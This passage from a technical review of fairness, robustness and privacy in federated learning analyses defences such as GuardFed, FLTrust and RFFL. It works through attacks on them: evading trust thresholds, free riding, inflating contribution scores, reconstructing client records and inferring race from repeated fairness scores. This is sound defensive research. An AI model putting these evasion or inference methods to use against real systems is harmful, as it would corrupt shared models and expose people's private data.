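GuardFed also uses trusted data, but to check fairness as well as direction. In the experiments, the server held 1 per cent of the original training data and generated synthetic records equal to another 4 per cent. The generator, a Gaussian copula, learns how each feature's values are distributed and how the features vary together, then draws new records with the same patterns.

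The server next trains a reference model on the enlarged dataset. To keep this model from learning the association between the sensitive attribute $a$ and the outcome $y$, it gives each record the weight

$$w = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)} .$$

Suppose half of the people in the data are women, 60 per cent of all people have a favourable outcome, and women with a favourable outcome make up 20 per cent of the total. Each of these women gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5$. Men with a favourable outcome make up 40 per cent of the total and each get a weight of 0.75.

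For each client, the server calculates two numbers. The fairness index, $\text{Fair}$, is the equal opportunity gap of the client's model on the server's data, so a high value is bad. The deviation index, $\text{Dev}$, is the cosine between the client's update and the direction from the global model to the reference model, with negative values set to zero. Despite its name, a high deviation index is good. The trust score combines them:

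$$\text{Trust} = \text{Dev} \cdot e^{-\tau\,\text{Fair}} .$$

The parameter $\tau$ sets how heavily unfairness counts. The server discards every client whose trust score is at or below a threshold $\Gamma$ and takes a plain average of the remaining updates.

Suppose $\tau = 5$ and $\Gamma = 0.3$, and two clients both have a deviation index of 0.8. The first has a gap of 0.05 and the second a gap of 0.40. Their scores are

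$$0.8\,e^{-0.25} = 0.62 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8\,e^{-2} = 0.11 ,$$

so the server keeps the first client and discards the second. At $\tau = 1$ the scores would be 0.76 and 0.54, and both would pass. At $\tau = 50$ even the first client would score only 0.07. This may be why the model broke down completely at $\tau = 50$ in one of the tests with split attackers, since a server that rejects nearly everyone has little left to learn from. The paper does not give the threshold it used, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

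### How strong the evidence for GuardFed is

On COMPAS, GuardFed had the smallest gap of any method whose accuracy stayed above 60 per cent, under every attack and both ways of dividing the data. Raising the share of split attackers from zero to half changed its accuracy by less than 1.5 points, and its gap peaked at about 0.05 on COMPAS and 0.08 on Adult.

The results on Adult are less one-sided. Under the split attack with heterogeneous data, GuardFed was 82.6 per cent accurate with a gap of 0.015, compared with 82.1 per cent and 0.018 for the ordinary median. When clients held similar data, the median had the smaller gap, 0.020 compared with 0.051. GuardFed's advantage was clearer when attackers only swapped attributes. On heterogeneous data, its gap under that attack was 0.011, compared with 0.133 for the median.

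Some of the published figures also look wrong. On Adult, the demographic parity gaps for FLTrust and the hybrid are identical to three decimal places in nine of ten settings. Their equal opportunity gaps in the same settings differ, in one case by 0.133, so the two methods cannot have produced the same models. The tables also include no margins of error. GuardFed's lead over the hybrid on COMPAS is large enough that even considerable noise would not erase it, but the small differences on Adult are not reliable.

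### Attackers who know the rule

The GuardFed researchers did not test their method against an attack designed to evade it. Cao and colleagues did test FLTrust this way, with an attacker that knew every client's update and the server's own. FLTrust stayed about as accurate as plain averaging is without an attack when up to 40 per cent of clients were malicious, and on some datasets when up to 60 per cent were. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

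Those results do not carry over to GuardFed, because small changes to FLTrust can remove the protection it gives. When Cao and colleagues left out the rescaling of updates, an attack that sends very long updates raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 5 to 94 per cent. GuardFed's published rule does not rescale updates. Its deviation index ignores length, and its fairness index would catch a very long update only if the resulting model treated the two groups differently. An attacker with a passing score could dominate the average with one such update, as under Fairis without clipping. Adding FLTrust's rescaling or a limit on length would be an easy fix.

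The threshold creates another opening. Every client that passes counts equally, so an attacker gains nothing from a trust score above the minimum. With $\tau = 5$, $\Gamma = 0.3$ and a deviation index of 0.8, a client passes as long as

$$\text{Fair} < \frac{\ln(0.8/0.3)}{5} = 0.20 .$$

An attacker could therefore submit models with a gap of 0.19 in every round and keep full influence. The attacker would have to estimate the gap without seeing the server's data, but public data on a similar population might be good enough. Using the trust score as a weight, as FLTrust does, would reduce this attacker's influence without excluding it.

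GuardFed also checks only one sensitive attribute, with two values. A server that tests for differences between racial groups might miss an attack that harms women. The researchers list attributes with more than two values as future work.

### Who supplies the trusted data

Trusted data are easy to collect for some tasks. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create such a dataset, and suggest hiring people to label handwritten digits. Employees and hired labelers cannot produce records of who reoffended or repaid a loan. The server would need real people's histories, including the outcome and the sensitive attribute, and collecting those would reduce their privacy. In the GuardFed experiments, the trusted records came from the research dataset.

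*OursFed* is instead meant to make clients' own reports more useful. It combines a contract with the clients and a robust method of estimating group fairness.

A small trusted sample also gives a noisy measure of fairness. If the server has 60 real records, half with a positive outcome, and two groups of equal size, the equal opportunity gap is calculated from only about 15 people in each group. A model that truly approves half of the qualified people in each group would typically show a gap of more than 0.1 on such a sample by chance. Adding synthetic records can't correct this noise, because the generator was trained on the same 60 records. In the GuardFed tests on Adult under the split attack, enlarging the server's dataset from 4 to 10 per cent of the full dataset reduced the gap from about 0.07 to 0.01.

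### What happens if the trusted data are biased

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with trusted data that over-represented one class. The table shows its percentage accuracy on two ten-class datasets. A representative sample of either would have 10 per cent of its examples in each class. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks.

| Dataset | Share of trusted data from one class | No attack | Worst attack |
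|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 10% | 89 | 86 |
| Fashion MNIST | 40% | 88 | 84 |
| Fashion MNIST | 60% | 85 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 82 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 82 | 73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 79 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 10 | 10 |

FLTrust tolerated moderate bias in the server's sample well, but at 60 per cent bias the worst attack reduced its accuracy on Fashion MNIST to the level of guessing. Without an attack, accuracy at that level of bias was only 4 points lower than with a representative sample, so an operator who tested the system only with honest clients would not discover the weakness.

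These tests concern the mix of classes, and the GuardFed researchers report no comparable test for demographic groups. Wrong labels are also a problem, as they were for Fairis. If past discrimination has led the server's trusted records to list good borrowers from one group as defaulters, a model that rejects those people can still have a fairness index of zero. It may even get a favourable deviation index, because the server trained its reference model on the same labels. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone, such as an insider, poisons the trusted data.

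Even if the server's sample is accurate and representative, it describes the population as a whole, so the server can miss unfairness at individual clients. In *FeDa4Fair*, Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues call this the "illusion of fairness".

### Honest clients with unusual data

The GuardFed paper does not report how many honest clients the server rejected, so the method's effect on minorities is unknown. The experiments were also not a hard test of this. The researchers divided the data with a Dirichlet distribution, a common way to simulate clients with uneven data, and described their setting, 5, as highly heterogeneous. But at that setting, with two equally common outcomes, about two thirds of clients would have between 35 and 65 per cent positive cases, and a client that holds nearly all the data on some group would be very rare.

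Judging by the formula, such a client would probably be at risk. Suppose its model is fair, with a gap of 0.05, but it serves people who are rare elsewhere. Its update therefore differs from the server's, and its deviation index is 0.25. At $\tau = 5$ its trust score is 0.19, below the threshold of 0.3 in the earlier example. An attacker with a gap of 0.19 and a deviation index of 0.8 scores 0.31 and passes.

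Rance and Svoboda give a reason to think that no defence can avoid this problem by looking at the updates alone. If only one client has examples of a kind of case, the same update from that client could be honest under one task and harmful under another. A server that doesn't know the right answers for those cases can't tell which it is. Trusted data can supply the missing answers, but only for cases they include. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, a random sample of 100 people has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of its members. A copula can't fill this gap, since it takes the values of each feature from the sample.

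The reference model may also become less reliable late in training, because GuardFed's published algorithm trains it only once, at the start. FLTrust instead trains a new server update from the current global model in every round. As GuardFed's global model learns from many clients and becomes better than the reference model, useful updates could point away from the reference model.

### When most clients are unreliable

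Defences that compare clients with one another need an honest majority, but defences that use the server's own data do not. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust still worked on handwritten digits when 90 per cent of clients carried out some of the standard attacks. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a different method from GuardFed, is also designed to protect training when more than half of the clients are malicious.

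*Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (Wu, Curtis and Robinson, 2026) applies the idea to group fairness. Each client communicates with the server only once, so the server has no later rounds in which to notice and undo a mistake. The client sends a "proxy" dataset, such as synthetic records, which it is supposed to have corrected for bias.

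The server also holds a trusted sample equal to 0.5 per cent of each client's training data. It gives each client a weight, trains a model on the weighted proxy data, and tests the model on the trusted samples. It then adjusts the weights to reduce both the prediction error and the association between the model's scores and the sensitive attribute. It repeats this process up to 2,000 times.

Wu and colleagues tested the method with five clients and compared it with FedASL, which gives more weight to clients whose loss is close to the median. On one dataset, the model predicts which law students will pass the bar exam, and race is the sensitive attribute. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the demographic parity gap in brackets.

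| Unreliable clients | No defence | FedASL | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 88.2 (0.147) | 85.2 (0.040) | 84.5 (0.037) |
| 2 of 5 | 88.5 (0.225) | 85.8 (0.057) | 85.1 (0.038) |
| 3 of 5 | 88.6 (0.313) | 87.9 (0.495) | 84.7 (0.040) |

With one or two unreliable clients, the new method was only slightly fairer than FedASL. With three, FedASL made the gap larger than it was with no defence, because the median client was unreliable. In a simplified version of this test, in which the reliable clients all sent the same data, FedASL gave each of the three unreliable clients 31 per cent of the weight and each of the two reliable ones 4 per cent. The new method gave each reliable client half the weight.

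Improving fairness lowered accuracy by about 4 points on the law data, and by about 7 when the server targeted the equal opportunity gap instead. On a Dutch census dataset with three unreliable clients, the parity gap fell from 0.139 to 0.044 and accuracy fell by only 1 point.

The unreliable clients in these tests were the ones whose own data produced the least fair models, and they sent those data without correcting them. None was a deliberate attacker, and a client that fabricated data to defeat the weighting might do more damage. The trusted samples had only about 17 students per client and had to come from the clients' own records. If a client could choose which records to hand over, it could bias the test as well as the training data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such samples may not always be available.

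The method can also leave the people an unreliable client serves out of the fairness check. The server applies the same weights to the trusted samples as to the proxy data, so when a client's weight falls to zero, its population no longer counts. Wu and colleagues also measured the final results only on the reliable clients' test data. If the unreliable client is a hospital with biased records, the model's decisions may still affect its patients, but the reported gap doesn't measure how the model treats them.

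## Rewarding clients by contribution when some of them cheat

The attackers considered so far wanted to damage the shared model or make it biased. Contribution fairness gives clients another motive to cheat, because a higher score brings more money or a better copy of the model, so a client can profit without harming the model. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, give the example of MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project in which competing pharmaceutical companies trained models together.

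### A Shapley value for three hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B treat the same common diseases, and hospital C has the only data on a rare one. The table shows how many points of accuracy each possible group would gain over an untrained model.

| Group | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 20 | 20 | 5 | 24 | 30 | 30 | 36 |

The hospitals could join in six different orders, and the Shapley value averages over them. C joins first in two of them and adds 5 points, second in two and adds 10, and last in two and adds 12, so its value is

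$$\phi_C = \frac{2 \times 5 + 2 \times 10 + 2 \times 12}{6} = 9 .$$

The same calculation gives A and B 13.5 each.

A server can divide money in these proportions, but it can give every client a copy of the same model. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) describes a rule that gives the client with the highest Shapley value the full model and gives the others weaker models, in proportion to their Shapley values. Under this rule, A and B would get a model worth 36 points, and C would get one worth 24.

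### Cheaper scores and rare data

With ten clients, calculating Shapley values exactly requires training 1,023 models, so researchers use scores that take less computation. Leave-one-out compares the full model with one trained without the client. A and B score 6 points each, because either can replace the other. C scores highest, with 12, although it has the lowest Shapley value.

*Towards Fair Graph Federated Learning via Incentive Mechanisms* (2023) approximates a Shapley value with the cosine between a client's update and the combined update. This score takes even less computation and needs no test data or extra training. Suppose the model has two parameters, A and B both send the update (1, 0), and C sends (0, 1). The average points in the direction (2, 1), so A and B score 0.89 and C scores 0.45. C scores low because its update differs from most of the others, which is also why an attacker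 would score low.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, argue that Shapley values also underrate such clients, which they call Mavericks. In their analysis, Mavericks score below average early in training and about average later, even if they hold more data than others. All clients in the analysis are assumed to be honest, so the problem can arise without an attack. The standard of fairness is debatable, though, because it requires scores to be proportional to the amount of data, and a thousand near-identical records may add little. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) gives more weight to rare classes that the model handles badly on validation data. This raised Mavericks' rewards, but the server needs examples of those classes.

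### Free riders

*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the idea of a client that has no data but constructs updates to collect a reward. Jimenez-Gutierrez and Falkouskaya note that other free riders have data and computing power but choose not to use them.

The simplest way to free ride is to return the global model unchanged. If one of four equal clients does this under FedAvg, each training step is a quarter shorter but points in the same direction. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, proved that training can still converge to the honest clients' model, which the free rider then receives. A server can easily spot an unchanged model, so they also studied free riders that disguise it with random noise.

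A free rider can do better against a cosine score by repeating the previous round's combined update. Suppose one joins the three hospitals when that update pointed in the direction (2, 1). If the honest updates have not changed, the new average points the same way, so the free rider scores 1 despite having no data, while A and B score 0.89 and C scores 0.45.

### How RFFL sets reputations and rewards

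Xu and Lyu (2020), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, built a complete reward system on the cosine score. Their method, Robust and Fair Federated Learning (RFFL), is meant to reward contribution and resist attacks at the same time. In each round, the server scales every update $\Delta w_i$ to the same length $\gamma$ and combines them using the clients' reputations $r_i$ as weights:

$$\Delta w_g = \sum_i r_i\, \gamma\, \frac{\Delta w_i}{\lVert \Delta w_i \rVert} .$$

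It then updates each reputation,

$$r_i \leftarrow \alpha\, r_i + (1-\alpha)\cos(\Delta w_g, \Delta w_i), \qquad \alpha = 0.95,$$

and rescales the reputations so that they add up to 1. With $N$ clients, the server permanently removes any client whose reputation falls below $1/(3N)$, a third of an equal share.

Reputation also determines the reward. The client with the highest reputation receives the whole combined update. A client with half that reputation receives only half of the entries, starting with the largest, so its model improves more slowly.

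Suppose ten honest clients have cosines of 0.7 and two free riders send random numbers, which have cosines near zero. Each free rider's reputation falls by about 27 per cent a round, and the server removes both free riders in the fourth round. In Xu and Lyu's experiments, the server removed such free riders within five rounds.

Xu and Lyu measured fairness as the correlation between the accuracy a client reaches by training alone and the accuracy of the model it receives. With ten honest clients holding different amounts of MNIST data, the correlation was 0.98 for RFFL and 0.77 for FedAvg. When clients held different numbers of classes, the correlation was above 0.99 for RFFL and 0.65 for FedAvg. RFFL was also more accurate on average in both tests.

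This measure ignores the size of the differences in accuracy, so if three clients contributed 1, 2 and 10 units, final accuracies of 90.1, 90.2 and 91.0 per cent would count as perfectly fair. It also treats accuracy alone as contribution, so a client with only a rare class looks like a poor contributor. In the five-client version of the class test, one client had all ten digits, so none of the other four had a digit that nobody else had.

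### The attacks Xu and Lyu tested

Xu and Lyu added 2 or 11 attackers to 10 honest clients. The table shows the honest clients' accuracy (%) on MNIST when all clients had similar data. For label flipping, in which attackers relabelled images of 1 as 7, the table instead shows the highest accuracy of any client.

| Attack | Attackers | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | RFFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random updates (free riders) | 2 | 97 | 57–64 | 91–94 |
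| Random updates (free riders) | 11 | 97 | 41–52 | 92–94 |
| Updates multiplied by −100 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 92–94 |
| Each value replaced by its reciprocal | 2 | 9 | 17 | 92–94 |
| Label flipping | 2 | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| Label flipping | 11 | 91 | 96 | 94 |

RFFL was the only one of these methods whose accuracy stayed above 90 per cent throughout. Against free riders, it was less accurate than plain averaging, but plain averaging also gives the free riders the finished model.

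The free riders in these tests were crude because they sent random numbers, which rarely agree with other clients' updates. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tests a client that predicts the next combined update from the last few global models and sends the prediction as its own work. The attacker was the client that had scored lowest of the ten. On CIFAR-10 with uneven amounts of data, its share of the total score under RFFL rose from 0.045 to 0.196, moving it from last place to first. The attack also worked on four other scoring methods, including leave-one-out and a version of the Shapley value. It took 0.004 seconds a round, compared with 1.10 seconds for honest training, and left the global model's accuracy almost unchanged (70.9 per cent instead of 71.0).

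Five existing defences, including multi-Krum and a detector based on the trimmed mean, identified the attacker in at most about 3 per cent of rounds, compared with 10 per cent for a random guess. These defences mostly flag unusual updates, and an update that predicts the average well is closer to the average than most. However, Xu and colleagues assume the attacker sees the full global model. In the original RFFL design, a client with a low reputation sees only part of each combined update, which might make prediction harder.

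### When attackers push out honest clients

RFFL got good results against 11 label flippers because the honest clients ended up training alone, where the attackers could not affect them. The server had mistakenly removed them after they lost reputation. Xu and Lyu examined this further with five honest clients and two, five or ten attackers. In almost all of these tests, only attackers remained in the system at the end. The honest clients still reached good accuracy because MNIST is easy enough to learn alone.

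A small group can also target one client. Suppose two colluding clients join hospitals A, B and C and both send the update (0.6, −0.8). With equal weights, A and B score 0.98 and the colluders 0.74, but C's score falls from 0.45 to −0.18. If this continued, RFFL would remove C and keep the colluders.

*Fair and Robust Federated Learning Under Byzantines* (2024), a master's thesis by M. Azz, confirmed that simple attacks can lower honest clients' reputations until RFFL removes those clients. A second attack keeps everyone in training and gradually shifts parts of the combined update. RFFL was easier to attack when it had few participants. Adding robust aggregation protected it from the gradual attack.

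However, robust aggregation can distort the scores. Pejo and colleagues randomized a different proportion of each of five clients' labels, from none for the first client to all for the last, and scored the clients with a cosine-based method. The table shows each client's share of the total score.

| Random labels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
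| Krum | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.219 | 0.212 |

Under Krum, the two clients with the worst data scored highest. An approximate Shapley value did little better, even with plain averaging. It gave 0.203 to the client with clean labels and 0.189 to the one whose labels were all random. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) simulated an earlier reputation system, AutoDFL, and found that malicious clients could keep reputations of up to about 0.85 when data were heterogeneous.

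### Inflating the value of data

Retraining a model for each group makes Shapley values harder to fool with a copied update, but the clients do the retraining. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, showed how a client can exploit this. Suppose hospitals A and B belong to one company, which takes part as a single client with two blocks of data. The server has already trained the full model and now values each block. Whenever a test group contains hospital C and only one of the company's hospitals, the company trains on bad data, which cuts the group's gain from 30 points to 18. C then seems to make the model 2 points worse when it joins second, after A or B. C's value falls from 9 to 5, and the company's total rises from 27 to 31.

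The attacking client generally sabotages groups that contain less than its usual share of the blocks, and secretly adds its other data to groups that contain more, to improve their results. Zheng, Cai and colleagues tested this with three simulated rental companies that predicted rents. The attacker's Shapley value rose by 139 per cent, and the other two companies' combined value fell by 70 per cent. Leave-one-out scores rose more than 500-fold, though from almost zero. The false values also led the server to choose worse data. A model trained on the two highest-valued blocks was 83.5 per cent accurate, compared with 89.9 per cent without the attack.

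The proposed remedy, Truth-Shapley, calculates a client's total value only from groups that include all of its data or none. The company adds 24 points if it joins first and 31 if it joins after C, so its value is the average, 27.5, and C's is 8.5. The sabotaged groups no longer count towards these totals. In the groups that do, a client raises its value by helping the model as much as it can, so honest training is its best strategy. In the experiments, the attack had no effect on Truth-Shapley.

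This guarantee covers only one client acting alone. If the company registers A and B as separate clients, Truth-Shapley uses the original table again, and the same sabotage raises their joint value to 31. A loses 2 points by spoiling its training with C but gains 4 when B does the same. Two independent hospitals could also agree to do this.

Clients can also cheat by training on the server's test data. Pejo and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset with five clients. When the clients' data were similar, the attacker's approximate Shapley value rose by 160 per cent in one round. The global model also improved on the test data, and they ask whether this should count as an attack. But if the model has only fitted the test examples, the score no longer shows how useful the client is for new cases. The attacker needed the server's entire test set and the other clients' updates, which few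 clients would have.

### Payment rules that reward honesty

Clipping and outlier rules limit damage to the model, so they do little against a client that cheats without damaging the model. Rewarding clients fairly for their contributions also requires test data that clients cannot see, checks that one organisation is not posing as several, and payments that make honesty the most profitable choice.

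Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *FACT or Fiction*, show why ordinary federated learning rewards free riding. A client that uses $m$ samples, at a cost of $c$ each, while the others use $M$ has a total loss of

$$\frac{a}{m+M} + c\,m ,$$

where $a$ is a constant. Suppose $c = 1$ and $a = 1{,}000{,}000$. Alone, the client does best with 1,000 samples. If the others already supply 1,500, using 1,000 of its own gives a loss of 1,400 and using none gives 667, so a selfish client contributes nothing.

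FACT charges each client a penalty that makes it best for the client to use as many samples as it would when training alone. The server needs to know the client's costs to set the penalty, but a client that claimed a cost of 4 instead of 1 would have to supply only 500 samples. FACT therefore adds a competition, funded by the clients, in which reporting the true cost is the best strategy. The guarantee assumes that all clients draw data from the same distribution and do not collude.

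Auctions can also encourage clients to ask for honest prices. Suppose three clients ask for 3, 5 and 8 to train for a round, and the server hires the cheapest but pays it 5, the next-lowest price. The winner can't increase its payment by asking for more, and it would lose the job if it asked for more than 5. *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2025) applies a more general version of this idea to clients that have heterogeneous data and might otherwise misreport it to earn more. A client that asks for an honest price could still send a fake update, so the server still needs to check the work.

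*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) compares the data each client submits with the other clients' data, and gives the client less of the others' data if the match is poor. This requires clients to submit their data, which federated learning is meant to avoid. An honest hospital whose patients have a rare disease would also probably match poorly and so receive less data.

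Paying clients for the value of their data can also conflict with rewarding honesty. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studied payments based on how much data each client contributes. It proved that, for two clients and under certain technical conditions, the only such rule that makes honesty the best strategy reimburses each client's costs, plus or minus a constant. A client with valuable data would then earn no more per unit of cost than one with nearly useless data, which falls short of contribution fairness.

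These payment rules are designed for selfish clients, and a client that wants to ruin the model may not care about losing its reward. Bornstein and colleagues exclude malicious updates from their analysis. Zheng, Cai and colleagues leave open how to deal with a client that poisons the full model while inflating its own value.

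## What fairness information reveals about private data

Most of the methods described so far require clients to send information beyond their updates, such as a loss, a fairness score or the number of people in each group. All of these describe real people's data. Updates already reveal some private information, so the extra privacy risk of a fairness method comes from what its reports reveal beyond the updates.

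### What ordinary training already reveals

A curious server follows the procedure but studies every update it receives. A malicious server can also alter the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. Another client usually sees only the global model, which combines everyone's updates, but it can send poisoned updates and watch how the model changes. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) also includes privacy auditors as possible attackers. Rafi, Noor and colleagues (2023) warn in *Fairness and Privacy-Preserving in Federated Learning* that clients and servers can do more damage by colluding.

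The first reconstruction attacks, in 2019 and 2020, worked on small or older image networks and are a poor guide to current systems. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested an honest-but-curious server against five modern image classifiers, with each update computed from a single image. Only one classifier, Swin-T, leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the reconstruction almost entirely to noise. These results do not cover malicious servers, attackers with a model of what the images typically look like, or tabular data. They also warn that common medical-imaging systems, which use small networks and low-resolution pictures, resemble the systems that leaked in the early attacks.

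Banks and hospitals hold much of their data in tables, which a malicious server can recover far better. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a property of networks whose first layer connects every input to every neuron. If only one record $x$ activates a neuron, the gradient of the neuron's weights is $c\,x$ and the gradient of its bias is $c$, for some number $c$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the record exactly.

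Many records usually activate the same neuron, so the server gives all the neurons the same weights but different biases, making each respond to slightly more records than the one before. Subtracting the gradients of neighbouring neurons, after rescaling, leaves only the contribution of records that activate one neuron and not the other. Over several rounds, the server narrows the intervals between biases until each contains one record, which it confirms with an algebraic test.

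On US census data, the server recovered all 2,048 of a client's records within 11 rounds. In this test, the client computed one gradient over its whole dataset in each round. The attack also requires the client to accept the altered model without checking it.

Such risks have already affected a real project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the model's weights might expose patients' data, and the pilot was not extended.

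Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive if, for example, everyone in the data has the same disease. Models tend to have a lower loss on records they trained on, so an attacker can simply guess "member" whenever the loss is below a threshold. In *Res-MIA* (2026), this attack on a federated CIFAR-10 model identified 80 per cent of the members but also flagged 38 per cent of the non-members. If one candidate in 100 were a member, only about 2 per cent of the flagged candidates would be members.

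Attackers who interfere with training do better than those who only observe it. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) reports that a passive attack on hospital records was 64 per cent accurate under FedAvg, while one that also poisoned training was 90 per cent accurate. Replacing the average with a median did not reduce the poisoning attack's accuracy, which was then 91 per cent.

Differential privacy can stop some of these attacks. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a genomics challenge set by NIST, the US standards agency. With very weak protection ($\varepsilon = 200$), a combination of attacks found 31 per cent of members while wrongly flagging at most 1 per cent of non-members. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the same combination found none at that error rate. The evaluation covered only 116 records from one client.

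In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a person's record and tries to infer the rest. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) describes an attacker that looks for the missing values whose gradients best match the client's update. This works less well on large datasets, where each person contributes little to the gradient. A malicious server can instead keep sending a client's own model back to that client, so that the model learns only from that client's data, and then infer the attribute from the model.

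### What fairness methods add

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* that correcting bias usually requires the server to know something about how the training data are distributed, so clients have to share more. The table shows what information some of the methods in earlier sections use.

| Information | Methods | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
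| Losses | AFL | How well the model fits a client's data, which on a phone means one person's data |
| Fairness scores | FairFed, Fairis, FairTrade | Changes in the model's decisions about each group |
| Group counts | FairFed, FedGFT | How many people from each group the clients serve |
| Trusted records with sensitive attributes | GuardFed | The attributes themselves |

Two successive fairness scores can reveal one person's group, even though each score summarises many people. Suppose a bank has 20 minority customers and 80 majority customers, and reports its demographic parity gap in every round. The model approves 10 minority customers (50 per cent) and 48 majority customers (60 per cent), so the gap is 0.10. In the next round, it makes the same decisions except that it approves one more customer. If that customer belongs to the minority, the minority's approval rate rises to 55 per cent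 and the gap falls to 0.05. If the customer belongs to the majority, the majority's rate rises to 61.25 per cent and the gap grows to 0.1125. Anyone who knows whose decision changed can therefore work out that customer's group from the two scores.

When a group is very small, a single fairness score can reveal the model's decision about one person. Suppose a client has 50 good borrowers, only one of whom belongs to a minority, and the model rejects one of the 50. The equal opportunity gap is 1 if the rejected borrower is the minority member, and 1/49, or about 0.02, otherwise.

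In both examples, the attacker must know the model's decisions about individuals, which a server normally lacks the data to work out. A malicious server could first recover customers' records with an attack like Diana and colleagues'. If the bank had left race out of the training data, the server could then infer it from the fairness scores.

Other clients may learn something too. In the earlier example of two banks under FairFed, the banks' components of the pooled gap were 0 and −0.98. Secure aggregation hides the separate components from the server, but the first bank knows its own component is 0, so it can calculate the second bank's from the announced total.

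### Recovering everyone's race from 40 scores

*Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) studies this leak in a company where the developers know everyone's features except race, which only a compliance team knows. The developers submit models, and the team replies with each model's demographic parity gap.

Each reply is a linear equation. If model $i$ gives person $j$ the prediction $h_i(x_j)$, the gap is

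$$SP_i = \sum_j h_i(x_j)\, v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is $1/N_1$ for each of the $N_1$ people in the advantaged group and $-1/N_0$ for each of the $N_0$ in the other. The developers know the predictions and the gaps, so with as many suitably different models as people they can solve for every $v_j$. When the second group is small, they need far fewer models, roughly in proportion to $N_0 \log(n/N_0)$ for $n$ people.

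Hamman and colleagues tested this on 100 people from the Adult dataset, about a tenth of them Black and the rest White. They made 40 models by adding small random changes to one model's predictions. The models were 86 per cent accurate on average, so they would not have looked suspicious. The 40 models' fairness scores revealed the race of all 100 people. With 25 scores, the attack was right 63 per cent of the time, averaged over the two groups, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For 1,000 people, 400 scores were enough to reveal everyone's race.

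Publishing the gap without its sign would not prevent this. The attacker could still divide people into two groups and would often know which group was smaller.

A federated server that receives a score in every round could collect 40 scores quickly. It would also need the features of the people used to compute them, and each client would have to keep testing the same people. The developers in Hamman and colleagues' study had those features and a fixed set of people from the start, so the result shows what a well-informed attacker could do.

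### Membership risk after training for fairness

Fair training may also make the model itself reveal more. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained decision trees with and without a constraint that error rates be nearly equal across groups. They then ran a membership attack with a separate loss threshold for each combination of group and true outcome. They chose the thresholds that worked best, so the results are closer to a worst case than to what a typical attacker would achieve. The table gives their results for law students as percentages, averaged over 20 runs. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

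| Subgroup | Share of data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, unfavourable outcome | 2.7 | 43.4 → 54.3 | 10.8 → 11.8 | 71.1 → 81.8 |
| Non-white, unfavourable outcome | 2.3 | 70.1 → 54.5 | 28.6 → 23.3 | 72.6 → 74.5 |
| Non-white, favourable outcome | 13.5 | 99.0 → 99.6 | 92.2 → 94.0 | 54.1 → 55.5 |
| White, favourable outcome | 81.5 | 99.8 → 99.7 | 98.6 → 98.1 | 51.0 → 51.5 |

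In the first row, fair training raised accuracy by 11 points on the training data but by only 1 point on new data. The model had mostly memorised these students, which made them easier to identify.

Chang and Shokri conclude that fairness reduces privacy most for the "unprivileged" subgroups it is supposed to help. By "unprivileged" they mean the subgroup with the lowest accuracy, which here is white students with an unfavourable outcome. The risk for non-white students rose by less than 2 points. In a bank's marketing data, however, the risk rose most for a small minority, customers under 25 with a favourable outcome, who made up 0.7 per cent of the data. Attack accuracy for this group rose from 64.5 to 70.7 per cent.

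Tree depth affected attack accuracy more than the fairness constraint did. For the subgroup in the first row, fair training raised attack accuracy from 56.1 to 58.3 per cent with trees of depth 5, and from 87.4 to 95.5 per cent with depth 15. The correction method also affected the risk. On synthetic data, adjusting the predictions after training lowered the risk for the worst-served subgroup from 63.9 to 55.0 per cent, but it achieved equality by cutting another subgroup's test accuracy from 84.7 to 47.9 per cent.

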